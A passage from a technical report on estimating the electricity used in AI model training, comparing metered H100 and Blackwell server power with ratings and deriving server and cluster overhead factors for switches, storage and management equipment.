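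By these figures, CPUs and memory used 0.43 watt-hours for every watt-hour used by the active AI chips, compared with 0.03 in the Moshi estimate. Part of the gap comes from how Google measured power. Its servers hold the AI chips and the CPUs in separate trays, and Elsworth and colleagues read each tray's power from its power supplies. The "CPU & DRAM" share therefore probably includes conversion losses and anything else in the CPU tray, which the Moshi estimate would put in its residual. The workloads also differ. Serving systems handle a changing stream of requests, and AI chips tend to draw less power while generating text than during training, so the same CPU tray takes up a larger share.

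Across both trays, Google's active machines used 1.43 times as much energy as the AI chips, compared with a factor of 1.74 for the Moshi server. Google's higher CPU share is therefore no reason to raise the server overhead factor for training. Elsworth and colleagues also give a multiplier of 1.72 from active chip energy to total energy. This can't replace 1.74 or 1.82 as a server factor because it already includes idle machines and the building's overheads, so applying PUE to it would count the cooling twice.

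## Measured server power compared with the rating

A meter on a server's power cable measures the combined power used by the GPUs, CPUs, memory and fans and lost in conversion, so nobody has to estimate each part. In most public measurements of this kind, H100 servers draw roughly three quarters of their 10.2-kilowatt rating while training language models, though some servers with more network hardware come much closer to it.

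### One server at Brookhaven

The most detailed tests took place at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) ran six tests on one air-cooled server with eight H100s, AMD CPUs and 1.5 terabytes of memory. They measured power once a minute at the rack's power distribution unit, which feeds the server, so the figures include losses in the server's own power supplies.

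Two of the jobs trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, from scratch. A third fine-tuned a model, built around Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, that answers questions about pictures. For comparison, the team also measured the server when idle, under the gpu-burn stress test, and under gpu-burn combined with a program that loads the CPUs and memory.

| State or job | Median power | Share of rating | Reported GPU utilisation | Duration | Energy |
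|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% | – | – | – |
| ResNet, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 46% | 36% | 26.75 h | 123 kWh |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 61% | 77% | 5.25 h | 30 kWh |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.92 kW | 78% | 93% | 8 h | 62 kWh |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 78% | 100% | 1 h | 8 kWh |
| GPU and CPU stress test | 8.43 kW | 83% | 100% | 1.3 h | 10.5 kWh |

The highest reading in any test was 8.48 kilowatts, 17% below the rating. A more demanding model would probably not have drawn much more, because the language model already drew almost as much as gpu-burn. But the server was running alone, so the network cards that normally exchange data with other servers carried little traffic. The air-cooled server in *Cooling Matters* drew a similar 8.16 kilowatts under GPU stress.

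The table gives median power, but energy use depends on average power. For the language model the two are close, with a median of 7.92 kilowatts and an average of 7.79. For ResNet with the larger batches, the average was 5.76 kilowatts, and multiplying the median by the running time would overstate the energy by about 10%.

### Why lower power went with more energy

The two ResNet runs differed only in batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each parameter update. Both made 200 passes through the same 50,000 small images. The run with smaller batches drew less power but used about four times as much energy, because it took five times as long.

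With batches of 512, each GPU received only 64 tiny images at a time, too few to keep it busy. Newkirk and colleagues attribute the low utilisation to frequent memory transfers that slowed the GPUs. The server draws 1.86 kilowatts even when idle, which comes to 50 kWh over 26.75 hours, more than the large-batch run used in total. Idle power during the extra hours accounts for about 40 of the 93 kWh difference between the runs. The rest arose because the GPUs and other parts drew well above their idle power during those hours.

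The comparison uses equal numbers of passes, which may not produce equally accurate models. A larger batch means fewer adjustments per pass, so a developer may need more passes to reach the same accuracy, which would reduce the saving. The fourfold difference also comes from an unusually small task. Larger batches would save less in large language-model runs, where the batches usually keep the GPUs busy already.

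Most of this difference comes from the number of GPU-hours. The small-batch run took 214 GPU-hours and the large-batch run took 42. Energy per GPU-hour varied much less. It was 0.57 kWh for the small-batch run, 0.71 kWh for the large-batch run, and 0.97 kWh for the language model. An outsider with an accurate count of GPU-hours would therefore account for most of batch size's effect on energy use without knowing the batch size.

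### A straight line from idle to full load

Earlier, a straight line between idle and peak power gave a rough estimate for a single GPU. The same method works for a whole server. With the Brookhaven figures for idle power and the GPU stress test, the line is:

**P = 1.86 + u × (7.97 − 1.86)**

Here P is in kilowatts and *u* is the reported GPU utilisation.

| Job | u | Line | Metered median | Error |
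|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, batches of 512 | 0.36 | 4.06 kW | 4.68 kW | −13% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 0.77 | 6.56 kW | 6.26 kW | +5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.93 | 7.54 kW | 7.92 kW | −5% |

The line's errors are −12%, +14% and −3% when its estimates are compared with average power instead of the median. The line does reasonably well here, but three jobs on one server are too few to establish a general rule, and outsiders seldom know the utilisation of a training run. For large runs, where reported GPU utilisation is usually close to 100%, the line gives nearly 8 kilowatts whatever the GPUs are doing.

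### What the rest of the server drew

Latif and colleagues did not measure the server's parts separately. If the GPUs drew their full rated power during the gpu-burn stress test, they accounted for 5.6 of the server's 7.97 kilowatts, and the CPUs, memory, fans, network cards, power supply losses and everything else accounted for the remaining 2.4 kilowatts or so.

The other parts could have drawn somewhat more power than this. Under the same program, the H100s that Vercellino and colleagues tested averaged 668 watts each rather than 700. If Brookhaven's GPUs also averaged 668 watts, the other parts drew about 2.6 kilowatts.

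Both figures are well below the 3.9 kilowatts that the residual method gives for the non-GPU parts of Kyutai's servers, which includes the manufacturer's design margin. The whole-server estimate for Moshi, 9.26 kilowatts, is 19% above the average for Brookhaven's language model.

Dividing 7.97 kilowatts by GPU power gives a server overhead factor of 1.42 to 1.49, depending on which GPU figure is right. The factor of 1.5 in the earlier worked example is a fair approximation for a server like this one, but the 1.82 from NVIDIA's ratings is too high.

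The server's non-GPU parts drew much less at idle. At the idle power measured at the Rockies laboratory, eight H100s would account for 0.58 of the 1.86 kilowatts that Brookhaven's server drew at idle, leaving about 1.3 kilowatts for everything else. Non-GPU power would then roughly double between idle and full GPU load, probably because the fans speed up and the power supplies lose more. For long training runs near full load, a fixed allowance of 2.4 to 2.6 kilowatts for the non-GPU parts should still be adequate.

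Subtracting those figures from the language model's average leaves 645 to 677 watts per GPU, or 92 to 97% of the rating. The lower end is close to the 647 watts calculated from Morrison and colleagues' logs for the larger Olmo 3 base model.

Other servers have much larger overheads. The hardware review site ServeTheHome tested two servers, each with eight H200s, which have the same 700-watt rating as H100s. *ASRock Rack 6U8X-EGS2 H200 Power Consumption* reports just over 2 kilowatts at idle and just over 10 at maximum load, with ten network cards installed. The server in *Supermicro SYS-821GE-TNHR 8x NVIDIA H200 GPU Air Cooled AI Server* also peaked at around 10 kilowatts, with a full set of memory and network cards that used about 1 kilowatt.

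With the GPUs at full power, the other parts of those machines must have drawn around 4.4 kilowatts, close to the 4.6 implied by NVIDIA's rating for the DGX H100. These are peak figures, so such servers may average less than 10 kilowatts while training a model. Even so, it isn't safe to assume 2.4 kilowatts for the non-GPU parts of every eight-GPU server, especially one equipped for a large cluster.

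### Power readings from a public benchmark

Measurements of a single server don't capture what happens when many work together, so Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven readings with data from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the training benchmarks, companies train specified models to a fixed quality and submit the time taken and, optionally, power readings. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes a standard method for measuring the energy use of machine-learning systems of all sizes.

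The added data came from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company that trained models on up to 64 servers with eight H100s each. According to Firmus' *Global leadership*, an account of the submission, the readings came from the power shelves of racks whose servers were immersed in liquid for cooling.

Sixty-four servers running a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 averaged 7.67 kilowatts each over 57 minutes, or 75% of the rating. This is close to the figure for Brookhaven's language model, even though the 64 servers were exchanging data throughout. The highest average in the combined data was Brookhaven's 7.79 kilowatts, or 76% of the rating. Individual servers peaked at up to 8.76 kilowatts.

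Adding servers shortened the jobs but increased their energy use. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took 30 minutes and 3.39 kWh on one server. On eight servers, it took about five minutes and 5.43 kWh, or 60% more energy. For an image classifier, the same change raised energy use by 148%. Start-up and communication take up a large part of such short jobs, so these percentages probably overstate the increase for a run lasting weeks.

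The averages for jobs on several servers seem to include a share of the network switches' power. Newkirk and colleagues say their energy totals include the connections between servers, and multiplying average power by the number of servers and the hours run gives roughly those totals. Estimates that use these averages should therefore leave the same switches out of the cluster overhead factor.

### A formula for server power

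From nine jobs and 116,646 power readings, Newkirk and colleagues developed a formula for the average power of an eight-GPU H100 server during training:

**P = idle + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))**

P is in kilowatts, and *x* is the number of arithmetic operations each server does in one training step. The fitted α is 5.11, and β is 6.89 for transformers and 6.28 for convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition. Idle power is Brookhaven's 1.86 kilowatts. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but base 10 reproduces its prediction of 7.3 kilowatts for a large hypothetical cluster.

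As the amount of arithmetic grows, the fraction rises towards 1 and power approaches idle plus β, or 8.75 kilowatts for a transformer. It rises ever more slowly, so no real job gets there. In the GPT-3 run, each server did 9.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per step:

1. The logarithm of *x* is 16.97.
2. Dividing 16.97 by 5.11 + 16.97 gives 0.769.
3. Multiplying by β gives 5.30 kilowatts above idle.
4. Adding 1.86 gives 7.16 kilowatts, 7% below the metered 7.67.

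To fit the formula, the team gave each job equal weight so that long runs with many readings would not dominate. They estimated α first and then β, because fitting everything at once gave unstable results. They left out Brookhaven's small-batch ResNet run, in which memory transfers held the GPUs back, and kept the eight-server Llama run for testing.

The next table shows the formula's results for all nine jobs, and the error from assuming that each server draws either the combined rating of its chips (5.6 kilowatts) or its own rating (10.2 kilowatts).

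| Job | Servers | Duration | Average per server | Chip rating | Server rating | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 64 | 57 min | 7.67 kW | −27% | +33% | −7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64 | 2 min | 5.91 kW | −5% | +73% | +19% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 | 5 min | 7.73 kW | −28% | +32% | −9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 30 min | 6.78 kW | −17% | +50% | +5% |
| Llama 2 13B (Brookhaven) | 1 | 8 h | 7.79 kW | −28% | +31% | −7% |
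| ResNet-50 | 8 | 4 min | 6.36 kW | −12% | +60% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 13 min | 6.76 kW | −17% | +51% | −5% |
| ResNet-152, large batches (Brookhaven) | 1 | 5.25 h | 5.76 kW | −3% | +77% | +10% |
| ResNet-152, small batches (Brookhaven) | 1 | 26.8 h | 4.60 kW | +22% | +122% | +35% |

For the two longest language-model runs, the chip rating underestimates measured power by 27 to 28%, and the server rating overestimates it by 31 to 33%. The midpoint of the two ratings, 7.9 kilowatts, is within 3% of both measurements, but this is a coincidence of the H100's design and may not hold for other servers. In the small-batch run, measured power was below the chip rating, so the chip rating is not always a lower bound.

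The paper gives two sets of average errors for the rating methods. In the text, the errors are 27.3% for the chip rating and 36.8% for the server rating, compared with 11.5% for the formula, all on the jobs used to build the formula. In a figure caption, they are 21.8% for the chip rating and 42.4% for the server rating "across evaluated workloads", which probably include four test jobs as well. The caption lists the formula's error as 11.05% on the jobs used to build it and 5.39% on the test jobs.

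Neither pair matches the mean errors calculated from the average powers in the table, which are 18% for the chip rating and 59% for the server rating. The 36.8% may come from dividing the errors by the rating instead of by the measured power, since doing so for eight of the nine jobs gives 36.7%. In every version, the formula is the most accurate and the server rating is the least accurate.

### How much the formula adds

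In practice, the formula predicts nearly constant power for each type of model. For language models, it gives 7.0 to 7.3 kilowatts across the range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ operations per step. For the convolutional networks in the table, it gives 6.2 to 6.4 kilowatts.

For example, Newkirk and colleagues apparently overstate the number of operations per step for Brookhaven's language model by a factor of 100. They list 6.03 × 10¹⁸, but their own method gives 6.03 × 10¹⁶ for the batch size of 128 used in the experiment. Correcting *x* lowers the predicted power only from 7.28 to 7.14 kilowatts.

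The link is weak partly because *x* counts operations per step, while power depends more directly on operations per second. Doubling the batch size doubles *x*, but if the GPUs were already busy, each step takes about twice as long at nearly the same power. The formula doesn't account for how much of a run is spent waiting, and its error was largest for the job with the lowest GPU utilisation.

A rule of thumb therefore does almost as well. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton uses 75% of rated power, a figure from a talk by Newkirk about these measurements, but cautions that actual values vary widely. The percentage applies to the rating of the whole server, which gives 7.65 kilowatts for a DGX H100. Applying it to the 700-watt rating of each of the eight GPUs would give 4.2 kilowatts and leave out the rest of the server.

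The evidence for both the formula and the rule covers only one GPU generation and at most 64 servers, while the largest training runs use thousands. Most of the benchmark runs lasted less than an hour, and the shortest took about two minutes, so low-power start-up phases pull their averages down. On 64 servers, the Llama job averaged only 5.91 kilowatts per server, although its peak, 8.76 kilowatts, was the highest of all.

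Cooling also complicates the comparison, because Brookhaven's server used fans and servers immersed in liquid normally run without them. Newkirk and colleagues list differences between the two sets of servers in CPUs, memory and networking, but not in fans. Adding 1 kilowatt for fans, roughly the difference found in *Cooling Matters*, would raise the GPT-3 average to about 8.7 kilowatts, or 85% of the rating.

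That adjustment may be too large. Dell submitted one of the test jobs, the same Llama benchmark on eight servers, which averaged 7.29 kilowatts each, compared with 7.73 for the immersed servers. Meta's planners, however, allow 17.7 kilowatts for every 16 H100s, or 8.85 for every eight. For language-model training in a large air-cooled H100 cluster, 7.8 to 8.9 kilowatts per eight-GPU server is a reasonable range, with the lower end better supported by measurements.

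### Larger clusters and newer chips

Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, metered the whole of Kuma, an H100 cluster at the Swiss university EPFL, while it ran the standard supercomputer benchmark, which solves equations rather than training a model. With 80 four-GPU servers running and no power cap below 700 watts, Kuma drew 291.9 kilowatts, or 912 watts per GPU, including the network, storage and management machines. Brookhaven's server drew 996 watts per GPU under gpu-burn without any of that outside equipment. The comparison gives no sign that scaling up adds a large load, though Kuma cools its GPUs partly with liquid and the benchmark loads them differently from gpu-burn.

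Less than a year earlier, readings from Kuma's rack power distribution units had given 274.4 kilowatts for the same benchmark. The 6% difference does not directly measure sensor error, because the later meters covered more equipment, including cooling fans, and technicians had replaced faulty thermal pads that made some GPUs overheat and slow down.

Kuma also provides a metered test of power caps. Lowering the GPU limit from 700 to 450 watts reduced performance by 11% and the energy for the calculation, including network and storage, by about a fifth. The earlier calculation for a typical conventional language model suggested that a cap might slightly increase the whole server's energy use. The Kuma result is more favourable because this benchmark lost less speed for each watt saved, so it doesn't show whether caps would save energy in AI training.

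No public MLPerf training submission appears to include power readings for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The best available evidence is Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs in a 150-megawatt data centre. Each rack holds 36 GPUs, with one CPU per GPU instead of NVIDIA's usual one for every two.

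Before installation, Meta planned to limit each GPU to 960 watts, 80% of its rating, and set aside 49.2 kilowatts per rack. After measuring racks as they trained a transformer, its engineers found that they could raise the limit to 1,020 watts and still match the planned rack power. This implies that a busy rack drew about 1.37 kilowatts per GPU, including the rack's switches. The server overhead factor was about 1.34 if the GPUs were drawing their full 1,020 watts, and higher if they were drawing less. The 1.34 figure is below the 1.39 to 1.56 calculated earlier from published rack figures.

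Meta's measurements also suggest that some server readings may be too high. Its racks' power supplies consistently gave higher readings than an oscilloscope on the rack's input or the sensors on the electrical panels. The engineers corrected for this by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. They suspect that the gap comes from differences in averaging and from deliberate over-reporting, since under-reporting could lead an operator to overload a circuit. The MLPerf readings came from power shelves, so they may be slightly high for the same reasons.

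The power a Blackwell chip draws varies widely with the job. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, measured B200 and B300 GPUs in eight-GPU clusters. On some convolutional networks, the B300 drew 36 to 53% of its 1,100-watt rating. On a large vision transformer, which applies the language-model design to images, both chips drew 95 to 97% of their ratings. These figures exclude the rest of the server, but they suggest that demanding transformer jobs can keep Blackwell chips as close to their rated power as H100s are to theirs.

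Newer GPUs draw more power at idle. An H200 idles at 110 to 115 watts in ServeTheHome's test, compared with 72.5 watts for the Rockies laboratory's H100s. A B300 idles at around 180 watts, according to ServeTheHome's *ASUS XA NB3I-E12 Review A Massive 8x NVIDIA B300 GPU Server*. An air-cooled server with eight B200s drew just over 2.9 kilowatts at idle in ServeTheHome's *ASRock Rack 8U8X-GNR2 SYN B200 Review NVIDIA HGX B200 8-GPU Server*. That is about a fifth of the 14.3-kilowatt rating of NVIDIA's own DGX B200, a similar share to that of Brookhaven's H100 server. Reserved but idle hours therefore use more energy per GPU on Blackwell.

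### How many servers a rack can hold

The gap between rated and actual power affects how many servers an operator can install. Each of Brookhaven's racks can supply 70 kilowatts and holds five eight-GPU servers with a combined rating of 51 kilowatts, which leaves a margin of 27%. At the highest power measured in the experiment, six servers would draw 50.9 kilowatts, so Latif and colleagues conclude that each rack could take a sixth server and keep the same margin.

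This works only if the other servers behave like the one tested. Six machines like the H200 servers that ServeTheHome reviewed could draw 60 kilowatts at their peak, which would cut the margin to 14%. The Brookhaven readings also came at most once a minute, so they could have missed short spikes. The rack's cooling would also have to handle the extra heat.

Planning on average power is riskier for training, because GPUs working on the same model tend to reach their peaks together. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centres which found that operators could safely overbook power by only about 3% for training, compared with 21% for running finished models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Brookhaven result, because a rack planned around server ratings may have plenty of spare power even if one planned around observed peaks has little.

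Meta plans for less power than the combined ratings. It allows 49.2 kilowatts for one of its GB200 racks, which would need 72.1 if every part ran at its maximum. Ardestani and colleagues reason that all the components in a rack are very unlikely to peak at once, and that circuit breakers tolerate brief overloads. Some of the electrical panels, for example, can carry a 10% overload for 17 minutes. As a safeguard, if a panel or switchboard approaches its limit, software gradually lowers the power limits of the GPUs it supplies.

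The lower GPU limit also lets Meta run more GPUs in the same building. Its planners calculated that the site could power about 86,000 GPUs at 960 watts each, compared with 74,000 at the full 1,200 watts. Each GPU would be slightly slower, but the cluster would do about 11% more work.

Grid planners face the same uncertainty. One told Newkirk and colleagues that when a developer announces 100 megawatts of computing equipment, the problem is knowing "how much demand is that really". If the figure is the combined rating of H100 servers like Brookhaven's, and all of them are training language models, they would draw about 76 megawatts before cooling. If the developer has already planned around actual power, as Meta does, demand could come close to the full 100. The same ambiguity affects estimates of how many GPUs a site contains. Dividing the power available for Meta's racks by 72.1 kilowatts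 instead of 49.2 would undercount the GPUs by almost a third.

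## Network switches, storage and management servers

Besides GPU servers, a training cluster has switches that pass data between the servers, storage machines that hold training data and checkpoints, and management servers that start jobs and monitor for faults. The estimate accounts for this equipment with the cluster overhead factor, which is the power of all computing equipment divided by the power of the GPU servers.

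López-Rauhut and colleagues used a factor of 1.11 for Moshi, and Epoch AI uses 1.14 for GB200 systems. Both are much smaller than a typical server overhead factor. Misplacing the boundary between server and cluster can cause a larger error.

### Where the server ends

A DGX H100 server's power rating covers the components inside its case, including the network cards and the switch chips that link its eight GPUs. The InfiniBand switches that connect servers to one another are in separate racks, so their power belongs in the cluster factor.

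In the GB200 NVL72, the switches that link GPUs sit in their own trays. An estimate based on the whole rack already includes these switches, along with the 72 InfiniBand cards and 36 cards for storage and management traffic listed on NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* page. If the estimate instead treats each of the 18 compute trays as a server, the cluster factor must include the switches.

According to NVIDIA (2025), a block of eight GB200 racks and the supporting racks beside them needs 1.2 megawatts. The block's 576 GPUs account for 691 kilowatts of this, at 1,200 watts each. The table divides the rest in three ways, using rack and tray figures from earlier in the report.

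| What counts as the server | Power in eight racks | Server factor | Cluster factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays only | 907 kW | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| Whole rack, at 123.6 kW | 989 kW | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.74 |
| Whole rack, at 132 kW | 1,056 kW | 1.53 | 1.14 | 1.74 |

The last row matches both of Epoch AI's factors, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated them this way. If 132 kilowatts is too high for the rack, the server factor is too high and the cluster factor is too low, but their product is unaffected. Combining factors from different rows does cause an error. For example, multiplying 1.53 by 1.32 gives 2.02, which is 16% too high.

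The product still depends on the 1.2 megawatts, which looks rounded. If the true figure is between 1.15 and 1.25 megawatts, Epoch AI's cluster factor could be anywhere from 1.09 to 1.18.

### Rebuilding the factor for an H100 cluster

NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lists the parts of a cluster with 127 DGX H100 servers and 1,016 GPUs. It gives the expected peak and average power of each part.

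| Equipment | Number | Peak power | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | 127 | 1,295.4 kW | 1,295.4 kW |
| Switches connecting the GPU servers | 48 | 82.6 kW | 66.0 kW |
| Switches for storage | 16 | 27.5 kW | 22.0 kW |
| Storage servers (typical example) | 6 | 21.6 kW | 17.3 kW |
| Switches for management | 16 | 7.6 kW | 4.5 kW |
| Management servers and network controllers | 9 | 7.4 kW | 5.9 kW |
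| **Total** | | **1,442.1 kW** | **1,411.2 kW** |
| **Cluster overhead factor** | | **1.113** | **1.089** |

López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated their factor of 1.11 from this guide. The factor suits Moshi well because Kyutai trained the model on a cluster of exactly this design. They estimate that the servers used about 3.8 GWh, to which the factor adds roughly 0.4 GWh before cooling.

NVIDIA uses 10.2 kilowatts per GPU server in both columns because it assumes they run continuously at or near their peak. The measurements in the previous section were mostly lower. On average, the other equipment draws 912 watts per server, or 114 watts per GPU. For servers that average 7.8 kilowatts, this gives a factor of 1.12. The 1.11 is therefore about right for busy servers, although it combines peak power for the switches with an overstated figure for the servers.

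The factor is much too low for an idle cluster. Switches and storage servers stay on when no job is running. If they kept drawing their average power while every server idled at 1.86 kilowatts, the factor would be 1.49. For long idle periods, adding a fixed number of watts per server is safer.

Epoch AI says its server multiplier of 1.82 covers switches and storage, but by this parts list, applying it to a whole cluster leaves out 144 watts per GPU at peak. Dividing the 1,442 kilowatts by the rated power of the 1,016 GPUs gives 2.03, the ratio in Epoch AI's paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. NVIDIA's heat figure for the server gives 2.02, a slightly worse match. If the paper's ratio comes from the parts list, it already includes the cluster overhead.

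### Factors for newer systems

Two other companies have published power figures for clusters of newer NVIDIA racks. Vertiv (2025), which makes power and cooling equipment, allows 130 kilowatts for each GB200 compute rack and 14 kilowatts for each network and storage rack, and a block has eight of each. M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025) covers the later GB300 and divides the total power between what appear to be compute racks and supporting racks.

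| Design | GPUs | Cluster factor | Watts per GPU outside the servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVIDIA's peak figures | 1,016 | 1.11 | 144 |
| GB200, Epoch AI | 576 | 1.14 | 250 |
| GB200, Vertiv | 576 | 1.11 | 194 |
| GB300, M Computers | 576 | 1.14 | 260 |
| GB300, M Computers | 9,216 | 1.11 | 217 |

The factors barely differ between generations because the power used by switches, storage and management servers has grown roughly in step with that of the GPUs and the rest of the rack, rising by a third or more per GPU. Epoch AI applies a factor of 1.14 to every type of chip, partly on the advice of experts. The NVIDIA designs support that as a rough rule, but they aren't evidence about Google's or Amazon's chips, which use different networks. All the figures in the table come from planning documents, not from meter readings.

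### How network power grows with cluster size

A switch has a fixed number of ports, *k*. If a cluster needs more connections than one switch can provide, its designers arrange switches in tiers. In a non-blocking network, all the servers can send data at full speed at once, so each switch below the top tier needs as much capacity to the tier above as to the servers or switches below.

For *N* connected ports, the number of switches in a two-tier network follows from three steps:

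1. Each lower switch uses half its ports for servers, so the lower tier needs *N* ÷ (*k*/2), or 2*N*/*k*, switches.
2. The other halves provide *N* links to the upper tier.
3. Each upper switch uses all *k* ports for those links, so the upper tier needs *N*/*k* switches.

The total is 3*N*/*k*, or 3/*k* switches per connected port. A third tier raises this to 5/*k* per port. In the H100 cluster, each GPU has one port on this network and each switch has 64, so the two-tier formula gives 47.6 switches for 1,016 GPUs, close to the 48 that NVIDIA lists.

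The next table applies NVIDIA's figures for that switch, 1,720 watts at peak and 1,376 on average.

| Tiers | Most GPUs it can connect | Switches per GPU | Peak watts per GPU | Average watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 64 | 1/64 | 27 | 22 |
| Two | 2,048 | 3/64 | 81 | 65 |
| Three | 65,536 | 5/64 | 134 | 108 |

Network power per GPU rises in steps as a cluster grows. An H100 cluster with more than 2,048 GPUs needs a third tier of switches, which adds 54 watts per GPU at peak and raises the cluster factor from 1.11 to about 1.16. Operators can reduce the increase by giving the top tier less bandwidth, but this can cause delays when many servers communicate at once.

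Longer links use optical transceivers, modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. A two-tier network has four link ends per GPU, and a three-tier network has six. In both, one end is in the server's network card and the rest are in switches. The module in the network card draws power from the server, so that power belongs in the server factor.

The modules in a switch draw their power through the switch, so a peak rating for a fully equipped switch would normally include them. NVIDIA's guide doesn't specify whether the 1,720-watt rating includes them. If the rating excludes them, and each link end uses 8 watts (an illustrative figure), the modules would add 24 watts per GPU in a two-tier network and 40 watts in a three-tier one. The H100 cluster's factor would rise from 1.11 to 1.13.

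Real designs can need more switches than the formula predicts. NVIDIA's largest listed GB200 cluster has 9,216 GPUs and 1,040 InfiniBand switches, whereas 5/*k* gives 720. Each switch in the lowest tier connects only 18 GPUs, all from one rack, although it has enough ports for 32. This leaves ports unused but makes it easier to add racks in identical blocks. A single block of 576 GPUs has 56 switches, about twice the 27 that the two-tier formula gives.

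At 1,720 watts per switch, the network draws 167 watts per GPU in the single block and 194 in the largest cluster. This 16% increase is far below the 67% that the formulas give for adding a third tier, because the single block already has spare ports.

In the GB300 figures from M Computers, power outside the compute racks falls from 260 to 217 watts per GPU as the cluster grows. The first block needs about 0.15 megawatts of this power and each later block adds about 0.12, probably because some management equipment serves the whole cluster. Nothing in these designs supports raising the factor for clusters of up to about 9,000 GPUs. Larger clusters may need more switches per GPU, but none of the published designs covers them.

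### Network power in the MLPerf readings

The MLPerf submissions should offer a check on these calculations, because they report the power used by the network between servers (interconnect power) for each job. Newkirk and colleagues divided this power equally among the servers and included it in their averages, but they don't publish it separately. They describe it as estimated, so it may not come from meters.

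For 64 servers with 512 GPUs, the two-tier rule gives 24 switches, which add an average of 516 watts per server. That is 7% of the 7.67 kilowatts that the servers averaged while training GPT-3. Eight servers could share one switch, which would add 172 watts per server. But in the Llama benchmark, eight servers averaged 950 watts more per server than a single server did, over five times the switch's share. Differences in how busy the GPUs were must explain most of that gap, so the published averages can't be used to check the network calculation.

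The 7.67 kilowatts already includes the network between servers, so only storage, management servers and their switches need to be added. By NVIDIA's average figures, these draw 392 watts per GPU server, which makes the cluster factor 1.05 instead of 1.11.

Newkirk and colleagues also estimate the energy use of a hypothetical cluster with 20,000 H100s. They predict 7.3 kilowatts per server and add only the building's overheads and conversion losses. Storage and management would add 392 watts per server, and the third network tier that a cluster of this size needs would add about 344 watts, together raising the estimate by roughly 10%.

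### Storage and data preparation

The storage servers in the H100 cluster draw 1.5% of its peak power, less than the 1.9% drawn by the switches that connect them.

Training on text requires very little storage bandwidth. The smaller Apertus model processed 5,438 tokens per second on each GPU. At four bytes per token, that is 22 kilobytes per second, so one ordinary hard drive could supply 1,000 GPUs. For training on high-resolution images, NVIDIA recommends 4 gigabytes per second for each GPU, nearly 200,000 times as much.

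Training language models requires fast storage mainly for checkpoints, which can be terabytes in size and hold up training while the system writes them. A 5-terabyte checkpoint takes about four minutes to write at 20 gigabytes per second, NVIDIA's standard guideline for a block of eight GB200 racks, and 80 seconds at the enhanced guideline of 62 gigabytes per second. Slower storage may draw less power, but it leaves the GPUs idle for longer.

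NVIDIA recommends the enhanced level for models that combine text with images or other media, because their data often doesn't fit in the servers' memory. This level raises the reading speed from 40 to 125 gigabytes per second. If the power used by storage and its switches rose in proportion, the H100 cluster's average factor would go from 1.09 to 1.15. The higher factor is probably an overestimate, since faster drives don't necessarily use proportionally more power.

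The recommended storage speed per GPU has also fallen. Glenn Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputer storage, calculates that NVIDIA's guidelines for the B200 come to 156 megabytes per second per GPU at the standard level and 488 at the enhanced level. The recommended total speeds are the same for a block of GB200 racks, which has more than twice as many GPUs, so the figures per GPU drop to 69 and 217.

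Preparing training data can use far more energy than storing it. Ordinary CPU servers often do this work, so it doesn't appear in a count of GPU-hours or in the parts list of a GPU cluster. Recommendation systems are the best-known case. Zhao and colleagues studied Meta's systems in 2022 and found that storing and preparing the data took a large share of the power used for training.

Producing training data for newer language models can also take a lot of energy, because developers now use other models to write part of the text. In the earlier figures for Olmo 3, the processors that generated its data used about 970 MWh, compared with about 930 MWh for the GPUs in all the final training runs combined. An estimator should calculate this work separately, because no plausible cluster factor would cover it.

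López-Rauhut and colleagues leave out the collection, processing and storage of Moshi's training data because they lacked detailed information. Their factor of 1.11 includes the cluster's own storage servers, but not the machines that prepared 7 million hours of audio.

### Dividing shared equipment among jobs

Several jobs usually share a cluster's switches and storage, so an estimator has to decide how much of the power used by this equipment to assign to each job. Multiplying by a cluster factor assigns it in proportion to the energy used by each job's servers. Newkirk and colleagues instead gave each server in a job an equal share.

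The two methods agree only if all the servers draw the same power. Suppose one job's servers average 7.8 kilowatts and another's average 4.6. Multiplying server power by 1.11 adds 858 watts per server to the first job and 506 to the second. Dividing the power of the H100 cluster's shared equipment equally among the servers adds 912 watts per server to both. The equal split is closer to how switches behave, since their power depends little on GPU load.

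Another option is to divide storage power among jobs in proportion to the data each one reads. If a text model and an image model each used half of the H100 cluster, an equal split would assign both about 39 watts per GPU for storage and its switches. A split by data read would assign almost nothing to the text model and about 77 watts per GPU to the image model. The cluster's total is the same either way, but estimates for different jobs add up to it only if they all use the same method.

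An electricity estimate also has to account for shared equipment that stays on while servers are idle. López-Rauhut and colleagues assume that hardware is in use 60% of the time when they estimate the environmental impact of manufacturing, and they spread the whole impact over those hours. Their electricity estimate has no such adjustment, so it in effect treats the cluster as fully occupied. If only 60% of the servers were busy on average and the switches and storage drew constant power, spreading that power over the busy servers would raise the cluster factor from 1.11 to about 1.19 and Moshi's estimated electricity use by about 7%.

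## Cooling and power losses in the data centre

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the last factor in the energy formula, covers the electricity that a data centre uses for cooling and loses between the grid and the servers.

### What PUE measures

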